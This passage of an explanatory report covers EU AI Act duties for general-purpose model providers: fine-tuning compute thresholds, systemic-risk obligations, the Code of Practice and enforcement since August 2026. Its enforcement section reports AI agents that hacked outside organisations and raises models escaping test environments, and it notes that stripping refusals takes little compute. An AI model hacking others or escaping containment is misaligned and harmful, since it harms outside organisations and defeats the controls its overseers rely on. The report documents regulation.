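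6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

The firm fine-tunes it on 100,000 medical questions and answers, each about 500 tokens long. That makes 50 million tokens:

6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) ≈ 10¹⁹

This is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The firm would need about five trillion tokens to cross it, far more text than any symptom checker could use. Under the indicative test, the firm is the provider of its app but not of a model, and the upstream developer keeps its duties for the original model.

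DeepSeek's adaptation of Llama 3.1 probably also falls far below the threshold. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

Builders often don't know how much computation went into a model. If they can't find out or estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. If the developer didn't disclose the figure and the firm couldn't estimate it, the firm's threshold would fall about thirtyfold, from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²². The fine-tune would still be thousands of times too small to reach it.

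A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and the data used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model will too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might exceed the threshold, and described it as mainly forward-looking.

The upstream developer's caveats don't affect whether the firm becomes a provider. If its modification is very large, the firm becomes one whether the model card forbids medical fine-tuning or encourages it.

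Computation is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes. Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, so the people who published the thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face almost certainly used less computation than the threshold. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that stripping safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, but it would then have to pursue people who are often anonymous.

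### The most capable models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Providers must evaluate such models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. An open-source licence doesn't exempt providers from these duties.

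EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks these duties address. One firm's faulty health app is unlikely to be a risk of this kind, and the model in the worked example is below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk anyway.

A usage policy can't keep a model out of this group. A provider can contest the classification, but the European Commission doesn't accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason to remove it. Those mitigations can only help the provider meet its duty to mitigate the risk.

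The main guide to that duty is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and Meta decided in July 2025 not to sign. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, while other companies must show by other means how they comply and may receive more requests for information.

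The Code's safety and security chapter calls for mitigations that suit how a developer releases its model and that withstand attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning. Its examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring inputs and outputs, and keeping the weights private at first. Usage policies aren't among the examples, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a signatory could mention its policy. However, a written rule does little to stop someone who intends to break it.

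Elsewhere, the chapter lists usage restrictions as a way for a signatory to limit a model's release when its risks are unacceptable. Such restrictions suit hosted models better than published weights, where they would depend on licence terms that no developer is known to have enforced in court.

Signatories that release weights can't filter what other people generate on their own machines, so they have to do more before publication. They have to rely mainly on removing material from the training data and on refusals that survive fine-tuning. The Code's requirements to protect a model against theft end once its weights are public. Signatories must still keep assessing its risks, and they can, for example, monitor software repositories and public forums to see how people use it.

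The Code's copyright chapter makes a caveat compulsory for signatories, who must forbid infringing uses in their acceptable use policy or terms. For an open-source model, they instead warn users in the documentation, which leaves the licence open. Signatories must also take technical measures to stop the model from reproducing protected training content, so the caveat can't replace a safeguard.

Signatories of the Code must also assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment, which covers four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Signatories must give the people responsible enough money, staff, computing power and information. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed tended to see harm as another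 team's job, but a signatory must assign people to that job, at least for systemic risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine model providers during the first year of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a provider can also be fined for giving the Commission false or misleading information.

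The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some of the leading developers had to explain how they protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

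The question about monitoring is awkward for anyone who publishes weights. A developer can't answer it by showing the Commission a list of forbidden uses, because the question is how the developer knows what people are doing with the model.

Since then, the Commission has focused on incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. Uuk reported in November that it had asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as December.

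These cases may test when the duties begin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research before it puts them on the market. But the guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and providers of the riskiest models have duties throughout that life.

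The Commission has not publicly fined a model provider or ordered a recall under these powers, and no known case has depended on a usage caveat. A recall would work badly for open weights that other people have already copied. The Commission doesn't appear to have revised its July 2025 guidelines, although it promised to review them as it gained enforcement experience.

The AI Office has opened a channel for downstream developers to report a model's provider, according to EUbusiness. The symptom-checker firm could use this channel to complain if it asked for information about the model's limitations and the model's developer answered only that it had ruled out medical use. The Commission would then have to decide whether that answer satisfies Article 53.
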